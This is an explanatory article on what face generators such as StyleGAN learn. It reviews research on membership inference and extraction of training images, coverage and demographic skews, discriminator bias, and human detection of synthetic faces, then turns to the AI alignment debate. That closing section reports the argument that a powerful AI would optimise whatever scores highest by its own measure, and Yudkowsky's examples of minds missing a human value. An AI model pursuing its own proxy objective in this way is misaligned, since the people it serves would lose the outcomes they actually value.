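With 30 people in the training set, the attack was about 70 times as precise as guessing. With 880, it was only 1.4 times as precise as guessing and found three of them. With 111 or 220, it missed most of them but was usually right about those it flagged. Webster and colleagues considered that serious because privacy should protect everyone in a dataset, not just the average person.

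They also attacked LSGAN, an older design with a least-squares loss. Their version had nearly ten times fewer parameters than StyleGAN. On VGGFace2, the attack found 84.5% of the people in a training set of 58, with 80.3% precision, but only 2.7% in a set of 111. They suspected that the smaller network could no longer overfit to that many people. But network size alone does not explain the results. On CASIA-WebFace, all 20 people the attack flagged from an LSGAN trained on 220 were in the training set, while for StyleGAN the precision fell to 9.09%, below the 17.0% of random guessing.

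Adding many other people did not protect those with the most photographs. In a second experiment, the training set contained 2,000 people with 20 photographs each, plus a small group with 300 each. When this group had 80 members, the attack on StyleGAN flagged 32 people, 18 of whom were in the group. That is a precision of 56.2%, compared with 0.93% for guessing. The attack could not distinguish the 2,000 people with few photographs from people who were not in the training set.

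CelebA-HQ is more like the set of those 2,000 people than the small group. CelebA has about 20 photographs per person on average, and CelebA-HQ has far fewer. But a few people may have many more photographs than the average, and Webster and colleagues pointed out that nothing in the construction of FFHQ prevents such an imbalance. They did not attack networks trained on either dataset. Their attack also depends on how well the recognition network works, and it can only find people on the attacker's list, so a generator may still reveal people when the attack fails.

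### Copies from diffusion models

Diffusion models learn from training photographs more directly than GAN generators do. In training, a diffusion network receives a photograph with added noise and learns to predict the noise, or equivalently to restore the picture. A GAN's generator never receives a photograph. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023) saw this as a reason to expect more copying from diffusion models, and tested both kinds of model in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*.

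They first looked for copied training images in the output of Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that makes images from text. They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generated 500 pictures from each. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy. They confirmed 94 copies among the 175 million pictures using a strict pixel criterion. Most of the copies were photographs of a recognisable person, and most had at least 100 duplicates in the training data. Imagen, a larger model from Google, copied training images more readily, including three that occurred only once.

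For the comparison with GANs, they generated about a million images from each of several networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Network | Type | Training images copied | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's diffusion model | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN2 with ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
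| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

At the same FID, the diffusion model copied twice as many images as StyleGAN2 with ADA. Carlini and colleagues concluded that better generators tend to copy more, but the trend among the GANs is uneven. E2GAN copied more than DiffBigGAN despite a much worse FID. ADA does not rule out copying, since StyleGAN2 copied 150 images with it, although that is only 0.3% of the training set.

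GANs and diffusion models often copied the same pictures. The researchers' own diffusion models copied 1,280 images, and a StyleGAN trained on half of the dataset copied 361. The two lists shared 244 images, compared with about 10 expected by chance. Something about these pictures must make them easy for very different networks to copy. Duplicates are part of the reason, but removing 5,275 near-duplicates from the training set only reduced the diffusion model's copies from 1,280 to 986.

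Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, distinguish copying caused by overfitting from copying caused by the data distribution. If a company's logo always looks the same, even a generator that has learned the distribution perfectly will reproduce it. More training photographs would prevent the first kind of copying but not the second. The second kind seldom occurs with ordinary portraits, because two photographs of one person nearly always differ.

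Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, extracted training images with far fewer runs of the network than earlier attacks on diffusion models. He also extracted images from systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data. Some of these were copies of a training picture with parts changed, and he had to mask those parts to confirm the match. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes an attack that works on a single network without captions or the training set. These attacks exploit repeated denoising or text prompts, which NVIDIA's face generators do not use, so their success is weak evidence about whether StyleGAN leaks training faces.

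### The same faces from different photographs

The most convincing evidence of generalisation in face generators comes from diffusion models. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) split reduced-size CelebA photographs into two non-overlapping sets, trained one network on each, and gave both networks the same starting noise. With up to 100 photographs per set, each network produced near copies of its own training images. With 1,000, the results still resembled training images but were distorted in places.

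When each network was trained on 100,000 photographs, the two produced nearly identical faces that resembled no photograph in either set. These faces cannot be copies, since the networks had no training photographs in common. The result is also stronger evidence than a failed search for copies, because it shows that the particular photographs hardly mattered. It does not prove that the networks learned the true distribution, since two networks of the same design could share the same errors.

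GANs have not shown the same agreement. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that separately trained GANs did not give matching images from the same random input, and concludes that they had not captured the data distribution effectively. That conclusion doesn't follow, because rotating all the codes in Z leaves their normal distribution unchanged. Two GANs could therefore produce the same population of faces while assigning a given code to different ones. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) makes this point and suggests that researchers could in principle align the latent spaces first, but leaves studying GANs to future work. A fair test would be to train two StyleGANs on separate halves of FFHQ and search each for the faces that the other produces.

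### How long training can continue before copying starts

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, measured when copying begins. They trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 CelebA faces, reduced to 32×32 pixels in greyscale, and counted a generated face as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. In their main setup, image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping training between these two points gives good faces without copies, and the gap between them widens as the dataset grows.

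Bonnaire and colleagues found that the delay before copying began grew in proportion to the number of photographs, even when they used every photograph in every training step. This ruled out the explanation that the delay grows because each photograph comes up less often in a larger dataset. They attribute it instead to the shape of the function the network must learn. A function that reproduces individual photographs is much more jagged than one that describes the population, and neural networks learn smooth functions first. Larger networks started copying sooner. With enough photographs, a network of a given size could not copy them however long it trained.

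Bonnaire and colleagues expect their account to extend to other generators trained in the same way. GANs are trained differently, but some findings on them fit the account. Feng's experiments show a similar dependence on dataset size. When Webster and colleagues continued training a StyleGAN past about 17,000 iterations, FID stopped improving but their identity attack became more precise. That supports stopping early, although the attack measures recognisable people rather than copied photographs.

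Neither experiment shows whether the time before a GAN starts copying grows in proportion to the size of its dataset. The two kinds of model may also behave differently late in training. A diffusion model keeps its image quality as it begins to copy, whereas in StyleGAN2 without ADA, the discriminator can overfit and ruin the images before copying begins.

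## Which faces the generators leave out

A generator could make thousands of convincing new faces and still leave out many of the kinds of faces in its training data. If it produced only smiling women in their thirties, each one different, every sample would look realistic and a search for copies of training images would find none. Realistic samples therefore do not show that a network has learned the whole distribution of faces in FFHQ or CelebA-HQ.

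### Estimating variety from duplicates

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, estimated how many different images a generator can make by looking for repeats. They relied on the birthday paradox: among only 23 people, there is a better than even chance that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. If a generator draws evenly from $N$ distinct images, a batch of $s$ contains a duplicate with probability of about

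$$1 - e^{-s^2/2N}$$

This reaches one half when $N \approx 0.72\,s^2$, so a batch size that gives an even chance of a duplicate implies roughly $s^2$ distinct images. The test goes as follows:

1. Generate a batch of $s$ images.
2. Have a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates.
4. Repeat with new batches to find out how often duplicates occur.

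Exact repeats almost never happen, because the latent code varies continuously, so the test counts images that a person would call the same.

A batch of about 400 faces from a DCGAN trained on CelebA had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. That implies about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the roughly 200,000 photographs in the training set. A mixture of three DCGANs did no better. ALI, a GAN that also learns to turn images back into codes, needed batches of 1,000 for the same chance, which implies about a million faces. The duplicates looked quite different from their nearest training photographs, so the generators lacked variety but were not copying the training set.

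Earlier theory had predicted that a discriminator of limited size can be nearly unable to tell generated images from real ones, even when the generator makes only a limited number of distinct images. That number grows only slightly faster than the size of the discriminator. When Arora and Zhang enlarged DCGAN's discriminator, the estimated number of distinct faces rose almost in proportion before levelling off.

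The test dates from July 2017, three months before Progressive GAN, so these figures don't describe NVIDIA's networks. The estimate also assumes that the generator produces each of its images about equally often. If one face made up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 would contain it at least twice about 61% of the time, regardless of how varied the rest was. A high count doesn't rule out a narrow range either, because a million distinct faces could all belong to young adults.

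### Precision and recall

Precision and recall compare the generator's range with that of the photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, used the VGG network to convert 50,000 photographs and 50,000 generated images into lists of features. They drew a sphere around each photograph's point in this feature space, reaching to the third-nearest other photograph. Together, the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside it. Recall is the share of photographs that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images.

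Suppose each image has only one feature, and its sphere reaches just to its nearest neighbour in the same set. Four photographs have values 0, 1, 3 and 10, so their spheres have radii of 1, 1, 2 and 7. Four generated images have values 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 2.2. All four lie within some photograph's sphere, so precision is 1. The generated images' spheres have radii of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, and cover only the photographs at 0 and 1, so recall is 0.5. A weakness of this method is that an isolated photograph gets a large sphere, so a generated value of 17 would count as realistic because it is within 7 of the photograph at 10.

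Kynkäänniemi and colleagues applied the measure to StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. With heavy truncation, the generator had high precision and low recall. Its faces were clean but had similar colours, poses and backgrounds. The version that Karras and colleagues had chosen for its FID had higher recall and lower precision, producing more hats, sunglasses and colour schemes, along with some distorted faces. Two other versions had about the same FID, although one made good faces with moderate variety and the other made nearly all broken images.

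Full truncation ($\psi = 0$) gave high precision and zero recall. As the researchers relaxed it, precision fell and recall rose, but recall stayed well below 100% even with no truncation. The usual method pulls every code in W toward the average, which raises precision partly by making typical faces more common. When the researchers measured variety with FID, moving only the outlying codes inward, to the edge of a denser region of W, gave a better balance of quality and variety than the usual method.

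Removing minibatch standard deviation from training also raised precision but lowered recall. This is better evidence that the technique adds variety than its small gains in the digit-stacking test. Turning off progressive growing lowered both scores.

A low recall score can come from the measure itself, so StyleGAN's 0.399 in the StyleGAN2 ablation does not necessarily mean that the network misses 60% of FFHQ. In *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*, Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) compared two sets of 40,000 landscapes generated by the same diffusion model with the same prompt and settings. A perfect measure would give 1 for both precision and recall, but the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. They used different image features, so these numbers cannot be used to correct StyleGAN's score. The rise to 0.492 for StyleGAN2 is more informative than either score alone.

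Recall also doesn't measure how often a generator makes each kind of image. In a test described in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021), researchers replaced more and more of the generated handwritten digits 1 to 9 with zeros. Standard precision and recall did not change until the other digits had disappeared completely. A face generator could likewise produce far too few older faces with no change in recall, so finding such a skew requires counting the faces of each kind.

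### Objects missing from scenes

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured what GANs leave out of pictures of rooms and churches. A separate network assigned every pixel to one of 336 kinds of object, and the team compared the area each kind covered in 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs. They summarised the differences with the formula used for FID, replacing Inception's features with these areas. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older Wasserstein GAN, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two random samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so StyleGAN's remaining error was more than sampling noise. StyleGAN still generated too few doors, wardrobes and people.

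The team then checked what Progressive GAN did with the missing objects. They took photographs containing people or fences and searched for the closest image the generator's later layers could produce, using only inputs close to those its early layers supply. The search reproduced the generator's own images almost perfectly, so a large mismatch with a photograph probably reflected a limit of the generator rather than the search. In the reconstructions, plausible scenery replaced large human figures and the parallel bars of fences. Rarity in the data does not fully explain this, since the church generator left out people more than fountains, although people are more common in the photographs.

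Face generators may fail differently. In StyleGAN's faces, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found hats, microphones and objects covering part of the face mainly among the lowest-quality samples. The generator does produce these things, but often badly. Truncation then removes many of them, so someone who sees only truncated samples could easily conclude that the network had never learned them.

### Race, age and sex

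In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) estimated that FFHQ is 69% white and 4% Black, after asking online workers to label 1,000 of its photographs by perceived race. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) reported that 55.3% of the people in the dataset are female, 51.2% are aged 21 to 40, and only 3.4% are over 60. A generator that matched FFHQ perfectly would have these skews too.

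To test whether training worsens imbalances in the data, Maluleke and colleagues trained StyleGAN2-ADA on three sets of 12,000 faces in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the people were Black and the rest white. In each case, and for FFHQ, the mix of generated faces matched the training mix within the margin of error. With samples of 1,000, a share of 4% has a margin of about 1.2 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest loss of Black faces from FFHQ. A larger count in *Balanced Face Dataset* (2023) is consistent with these results. A classifier labelled about 10,000 random StyleGAN faces, 68% of them as white and 4.5% as Black.

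Truncation amplified the imbalance because it pulls codes toward the average face, which the majority group dominates. At $\psi = 0.5$, the share of Black faces from the FFHQ generator fell from 4% to 0%. For the generator trained on 80% Black faces, truncation instead made white faces rarer.

Perera and Patel found that diffusion models can amplify a skew during training, without truncation. They also trained StyleGAN2-ADA and a diffusion model on balanced sets, and StyleGAN2-ADA kept the balance better when the set was large.

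| Study | Generator and training data | Group | Share in training data | Share generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maluleke and colleagues | StyleGAN2-ADA, FFHQ, no truncation | Black | 4% | 4% |
| Maluleke and colleagues | StyleGAN2-ADA, FFHQ, $\psi = 0.5$ | Black | 4% | 0% |
| Perera and Patel | Diffusion model, FFHQ | Female | 55.3% | 58% |
| Perera and Patel | Diffusion model, Black and white faces from FairFace | White | 57.5% | 66% |

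The evidence on sex and age in StyleGAN2 is less clear. Maragkoudakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling Strategies for Mitigating Bias in Face Synthesis Methods*, generated 5,000 faces from a StyleGAN2 trained on FFHQ and used software to estimate age and sex. The largest of their four age groups was 21 times the size of the smallest, and one sex outnumbered the other by 2.63 to 1. The ratio in FFHQ is about 1.24 to 1, so the generator may have amplified the imbalance, but errors in the software could produce the same gap. The paper also names one sex as over-represented in its abstract and the other in its introduction.

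The study shows that the generator could make faces from under-represented groups, but random codes seldom produced them. The team took generated faces from these groups and sampled new codes on lines between their codes, which cut the age ratio from 21.3 to 11.4 and the sex ratio from 2.63 to 1.84.

The generators may also produce worse images of rare groups. Maragkoudakis and colleagues ranked their generated faces with an automatic quality measure and found mostly white men among the best 50 and mostly children of colour among the worst 50. *Limitations of Face Image Generation* (2023) reports that for a StyleGAN trained on CelebA, where over 58% of the faces are female, the higher-quality faces were mostly female and the outliers mostly male.

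Maluleke and colleagues tested this with human rankings. After they adjusted for the number of faces from each generator, 71% of the ten best white faces came from the generator trained on 80% white faces, and none came from the one trained on 20%. The three generators contributed almost equally to the best 500, so the advantage was limited to the very top of the ranking. The rankings may also reflect the raters or the photographs. When the raters compared real portraits, they chose the white person's portrait as more real-looking 55.2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference.

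Newer generators have not removed these skews. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined eight text-to-image systems and found that the racial make-up of the faces from each was far from the world's. In six of them, more than 80% of the faces appeared to be aged 20 to 39, a much narrower age range than FFHQ's.

### A discriminator that scored faces unequally

A skew could also arise in the discriminator, which supplies all the generator's feedback. Grissom, Lei and colleagues tested the discriminator NVIDIA released with StyleGAN3-R in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024). They scored the FFHQ photographs with it, then had 300 people label the perceived race of faces from the top and bottom 100.

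White people made up 72.4% of the top 100, only slightly more than their 69% share of FFHQ. None of the top 100 were Black, but a random 100 would contain only about four Black people. In the bottom 100, however, Black people were the largest group, at 47.2%, about twelve times their share of the dataset.

Brightness accounts for some of the differences in the discriminator's scores. Scores rose steadily with an image's luminance, a weighted average of its red, green and blue values. Very bright photographs are uncommon in FFHQ, so frequency in the training data alone doesn't explain the pattern. Images with red tones also scored higher, and several of the highest-scoring people had pink hair.

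In a second study, the researchers collected 1,043 pictures of Asian, Black and white men and women from Google Images, with at least 50 long-haired and 50 short-haired people in each of the six groups. Short-haired white men scored highest. Long hair lowered scores for men, most of all Black men, and for Black women, but made no substantial difference for Asian or white women. In a regression on the raters' judgements, long hair and dark skin were the strongest predictors of a low score. The paper plots these effects without giving numerical values.

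The second study is weaker evidence than the first because it used pictures cropped to the face alone, while FFHQ portraits include hair and background. The discriminator was therefore scoring a kind of image it was not trained on. Both studies cover a single trained network.

Grissom and colleagues interpret the score as reflecting what the network has learned a human face looks like, and argue that a biased discriminator will make the generator biased, but neither claim is certain. In Goodfellow's theory, an ideal discriminator's score depends on how common an image is among photographs compared with generated images, so a rare kind of face should not score low merely for being rare. StyleGAN2-ADA, whose discriminator has much the same design, roughly preserved the racial mix of its training data. The unequal scores are a flaw in StyleGAN3's discriminator, but the study did not measure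 whether they changed the generator's faces.

### What "learned the distribution" can mean

These networks are trained to match the distribution of faces in FFHQ or CelebA-HQ, which differs from that of human faces in general. FFHQ contains only selected and aligned Flickr portraits, so even a generator that matched it perfectly would not show how common each kind of face is in the world, or how people look when they are not facing a camera.

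Even for FFHQ, the claim depends on what one counts and how one samples. StyleGAN2-ADA comes close to the dataset's broad racial shares without truncation but not at $\psi = 0.5$, and users choose $\psi$ after training.

A generator can also match the share of each group separately but not the shares of their combinations. If age and race were unrelated in FFHQ, about 0.14% of its people, or 95 of the 70,000, would be Black and over 60. A sample of 1,000 generated faces should then contain one or two, too few to tell whether the generator makes such faces at the right rate, half as often or hardly ever. The audits of StyleGAN's output used between 1,000 and about 10,000 faces per setting, enough to check large groups but not most combinations.

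## How people judge the synthetic faces

NVIDIA released StyleGAN's code in February 2019. Phillip Wang, a software engineer who had worked at Uber, used it to build thispersondoesnotexist.com, which shows a new synthetic face each time a visitor reloads the page. Wang announced the site on 11 February, and CNN reported later that month that about 8 million people had visited it. PetaPixel's *This Website Generates AI Portraits of People Who Don’t Exist* (2019) quotes his announcement, in which he wrote that he chose faces because they are "most salient to our cognition".

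The server made a new face every two seconds and displayed it, apparently without selection, so visitors saw failures too. CNN's reporter noticed odd teeth, single earrings and strange skin, and saw nobody who looked older than middle-aged. Many later experiments used hand-picked faces, and their participants were much worse at spotting fakes than people who judged randomly chosen faces.

### Random faces from Progressive GAN and StyleGAN

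Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tested random samples in *HYPE*. Each judge saw 50 photographs from the training set and 50 generated images, one at a time with no time limit, and knew that half were fake. The score is the share of the 100 images that judges got wrong, so 50% means they did no better than guessing. Each generator had 30 judges, who had all passed a qualifying test with at least 65% correct on both photographs and fakes. They also earned a bonus for each right answer, so they were probably better at the task than most people.

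At 1024×1024, StyleGAN trained on FFHQ scored 27.6% with truncation ($\psi = 0.7$) and 19.0% without. The judges caught most of the fakes in both cases. In a timed version, the program shortened the exposure after correct answers and lengthened it after mistakes. Judges needed about 363 milliseconds on average to tell truncated faces from photographs, and 241 milliseconds for untruncated ones.

Zhou and colleagues tested Progressive GAN's faces only at 64×64, on CelebA, where they scored 40.3% and StyleGAN's scored 50.7%. At that size, StyleGAN's faces were about as convincing as photographs, with judges taking 62.2% of them for real, compared with 60.7% of the photographs. But the team truncated StyleGAN's faces and apparently not Progressive GAN's. Truncation raised StyleGAN's score by 8.6 points at full size, so it could explain much of the 10.4-point gap.

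### Selected faces from StyleGAN2

For *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy* (2022), Nightingale and Farid matched each of 400 StyleGAN2 faces with a real face of similar age, race, gender and appearance. According to The Decoder, they chose the synthetic faces for diversity and preferred plain backgrounds. In the first experiment, 315 people each judged 128 faces as real or synthetic and were right 48.2% of the time. Accuracy rose only to 59.0% among another 219 people, who first learned about common flaws in synthetic faces and then received feedback after every face.

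In a third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy the faces looked on a seven-point scale. The synthetic faces scored 7.7% higher, according to *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* (Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico, 2026).

People judged White faces differently from other faces, which the overall accuracy did not show. *AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the first experiment and found that people judged 69.5% of the White synthetic faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White real ones. For other faces the figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 new participants, all White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the synthetic faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. The participants who made the most errors on synthetic faces tended to be the most confident.

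These people were not simply guessing. Psychologists measure the ability to tell two things apart with

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the share of synthetic faces that a participant calls synthetic, $F$ is the share of photographs that the participant calls synthetic, and $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. The group averages give $H = 34.1\%$ and $F = 48.9\%$, so $d' \approx -0.41 - (-0.03) = -0.38$. Miller and colleagues calculated it for each participant and got an average of −0.49. A guesser would score 0. A negative score means that people noticed a difference between the two kinds of face and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

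Miller and colleagues attribute the effect to FFHQ containing mostly White faces, which would give StyleGAN2 more of them to learn from. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a generator on a balanced dataset.

### Cues that people misread

To find out what misled people, Miller and colleagues asked 610 other people to rate the same 200 faces. Each participant rated one of 14 qualities and did not know that some faces were synthetic. They rated StyleGAN2's faces as better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than the real ones. Participants in the earlier experiment had treated all three qualities as signs of a real person.

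People correctly took some other cues as signs of a fake. The synthetic faces were more attractive and symmetrical than the real ones, and their lighting was more consistent. But the cues people misread had nearly twice as much combined influence on their judgments. People also did not use differences in image quality, expressiveness and distinctiveness, which would have helped them.

A machine-learning classifier given the average ratings for each face identified 188 of the 200 correctly (94%). Each average came from about 20 or more raters, so no single viewer had that much information. Still, the result shows that even these selected faces differed from photographs in ways people could perceive.

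### Are synthetic faces more average?

Miller and colleagues based their explanation on face-space theory, which treats each face as a point in a space with the average face at its centre. Typical faces lie near the centre, while distinctive ones lie further out and are easier to remember. If a generator tends to produce the most common features in its training data, its faces should lie closer to the centre than real ones do. Consistent with this, raters found StyleGAN2's faces less distinctive than real ones.

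Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured the shapes directly. They used Nightingale and Farid's 800 faces and another 400 from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion system:

1. Software located 478 landmarks on each face, and the researchers aligned all the faces for position, size and rotation.
2. They averaged the landmarks of the real faces separately for men and women in each of four racial groups, which gave eight average faces.
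3. They measured how far each face lay from the average for its group.

The mean distance from the average face was 0.053 for real faces, 0.046 for StyleGAN2's and 0.047 for Firefly's. StyleGAN2's faces were about 13% closer to the average than real faces were. The method may slightly understate the difference, because the researchers measured each real face against an average that included it.

Geometric measurements support the claim that these synthetic faces are more average, but averageness did not predict whether people were fooled. Ivory and Nightingale checked 24 combinations of source, sex and race, and accuracy did not change significantly with averageness in any of them. More average StyleGAN2 faces did look more trustworthy in five of the eight groups, with the strongest effect for White women's faces.

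Averageness may still help some viewers spot synthetic faces. In *Too good to be true*, Dunn, White and colleagues (2026) tested 36 super-recognisers, people exceptionally good at recognising faces. The super-recognisers outperformed a typical sample by 15% and a group of motivated controls by 7%. Face-recognition networks also placed the synthetic faces nearer than real ones to the average, or centre, of face-space, and super-recognisers were more likely to call a face synthetic the more central it was. The controls showed no such pattern, which fits Ivory and Nightingale's result for ordinary viewers.

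The finding may not apply to every generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026) used faces from diffusion models, and its participants rated the real faces as slightly more average than the synthetic ones and called them real more often. Selection may also make the StyleGAN2 faces more average. StyleGAN often draws hats and partly covered faces badly, so researchers who discard flawed images probably discard many unusual faces too. Measuring random, untruncated samples would show how much of the effect comes from the generator.

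### Training super-recognisers

In *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether practice helps super-recognizers detect such faces. They selected 80 StyleGAN3 faces and 80 FFHQ photographs, each showing one person with no hat, glasses or hand over the face. Participants had up to ten seconds to judge each image.

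Without training, super-recognisers identified 41% of the synthetic faces and ordinary participants about 31%. Both groups tended to call faces real, which lowers these percentages. With this tendency accounted for, the super-recognisers were at chance, with a $d'$ of 0.02. The ordinary participants later used as the comparison for training had a $d'$ of −0.49, the same as in Miller's experiment.

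In about five minutes of training, new participants saw six synthetic faces with visible flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and then judged ten faces with feedback. Trained super-recognisers identified 64% of the synthetic faces and had a $d'$ of 0.74. Trained ordinary participants identified 51%, but their $d'$ of −0.07 was still no better than chance. In a separate task, participants saw a real face and a synthetic one side by side and picked the fake. Training raised accuracy from 54% to 64% among super-recognisers and from 42% to 48% among ordinary participants.

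Training on visible flaws helped both groups about equally, so Gray and colleagues concluded that super-recognisers normally rely on other cues. With training, super-recognisers' accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points on 55 of the 80 synthetic faces. Most of these carefully chosen portraits therefore seem to have contained something that a trained viewer could use to identify them as synthetic.

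Gray and colleagues suggest that their task was harder than earlier ones because StyleGAN3 makes more realistic faces than StyleGAN2. But the studies also used different images and participants, and excluding hats and glasses removed some of the things GANs render worst.

Sulimani and colleagues found that people can sometimes tell synthetic faces from real ones. Their 54 participants correctly classified 64.9% of synthetic faces from the website Generated Photos and 64.7% of real ones, although the researchers had turned the images grey and cropped out the hair. However, the participants had already studied the same faces in a memory task, and the real faces came from the Chicago Face Database, so differences in photography may also have helped.

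### Where FID and human judgement part

Zhou and colleagues found almost no relation between FID and their human scores. Across six sets of faces, the rank correlation was −0.029, where −1 would be perfect agreement. This result depends heavily on one set, StyleGAN's truncated 64×64 faces, which had the best human score and by far the worst FID, 131.7. Without it, the correlation among the other five would be −0.8. Five sets from two datasets are too few to establish that FID agrees with human judgment, but they don't show that FID is useless.

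Truncation causes a more consistent disagreement between human judgments and FID. On FFHQ, it made StyleGAN's faces more convincing to people but worsened FID from 4.4 to 13.8. FID worsens because truncation reduces the variety of faces, which someone judging one face at a time has little chance to notice.

In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) compared FID with human judgments within a single generator. They trained CGS-GAN, a newer design for heads, on a cleaned FFHQ dataset and saved 24 versions of the model as its FID fell from 20.84 to 4.68. Twenty participants saw 720 photographs and 30 truncated images from each version, for 350 milliseconds each, and judged whether they were real.

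Here human judgement broadly followed FID. In the team's statistical model, each additional point of FID reduced the odds that a participant would call a face real by about 27%. Participants called the best synthetic faces real more often than they did the photographs. Participants disagreed considerably with one another, though less about the worst images.

The exceptions often involved glasses or skin. Badly drawn glasses made faces from versions with a low FID look fake, and well-drawn glasses made faces from poorer versions look real. People also disliked unnatural skin texture, which didn't have much effect on FID. This is further evidence that Inception's features respond poorly to some details of a face.

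Nierula and colleagues identified these causes by inspecting example images, not by adding or removing glasses. Some disagreement was also inevitable because FID describes a whole set of images. The researchers gave each face the score of the generator version that produced it, although even a good generator makes some bad faces.

### What fooling people can show about the network

The table compares how often people judged synthetic faces and photographs to be real. If people could not tell the two apart, the percentages would be equal.

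| Study | Generator | Choice of synthetic faces | Synthetic faces taken for real | Photographs taken for real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN | Random, no truncation | 18.5% | 80.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | StyleGAN | Random, $\psi = 0.7$ | 28.4% | 73.2% |
| Miller and colleagues, reanalysis | StyleGAN2 | Selected, not White | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Miller and colleagues, new participants | StyleGAN2 | Selected, White | 65.9% | 51.1% |
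| Sulimani and colleagues | Generated Photos | Matched to real faces, cropped | 35.1% | 64.7% |

Image selection does not explain the whole difference between the first two rows and the next two, because StyleGAN2 removed some of StyleGAN's visible flaws and Zhou's judges had passed a test. But no experiment here shows that people fail to recognise random, untruncated faces from any of NVIDIA's networks as synthetic when they see them at full size. Miller and colleagues defend screening on the grounds that people who use synthetic faces online also discard the bad ones. Screening therefore makes their results relevant to fraud, but less informative about the generator's full output.

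Even with random samples, human judgement is a poor test for rare failures. If 1% of a generator's faces were grotesque, a judge who saw 50 faces would have about a 60% chance of seeing no grotesque ones, and the failures would lower Zhou's score by at most half a point. Judges also cannot tell which kinds of face a generator leaves out. Nightingale and Farid chose equal numbers of Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces for their set, so its balance does not show how often StyleGAN2 produces each group.

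A generator that reproduced its training photographs would also fool people, since an exact copy looks the same as the original. Only the separate tests for copying make it unlikely that the synthetic faces are copies.

A viewer's visual system may detect a difference even when the viewer answers wrongly. *Harnessing Quantitative Creativity to Explore the Uncanny Valley of Synthetic Faces*, by Ramaswamy and Chockler, cites a 2022 study in which real and synthetic faces produced different brain activity in people who could barely tell them apart.

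The experiments provide some evidence of learning. People look at faces all their lives, so a generator could hardly fool them this often without getting the usual features and their arrangement right. Miller's raters found StyleGAN2's faces better proportioned than real ones, which suggests that the network combines features well, at least for the faces that passed screening. But participants saw only one picture of each synthetic person, so they could not judge whether the proportions would stay consistent from other angles.

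## Have the networks learned what a face is? The dispute and its use in AI alignment

The StyleGAN networks have learned a good deal about faces, judging by random samples. They nearly always put the features in the right places, although teeth, earrings and backgrounds often go wrong. Since 2019, people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what humans want, have argued about what this implies. Some take it as a sign that AI could learn human values well enough to be safe. Others reply that a powerful AI would search for whatever scores highest by its own measure, which is a much harder test of what it has learned than producing ordinary faces.

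### The claim that value is fragile

The dispute began with *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. He argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morality in detail. Human value has several dimensions, and he thought that losing just one could ruin the result.

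Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might value the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether it had actually done either. A third might make real discoveries but have no conscious experience of them, though he was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

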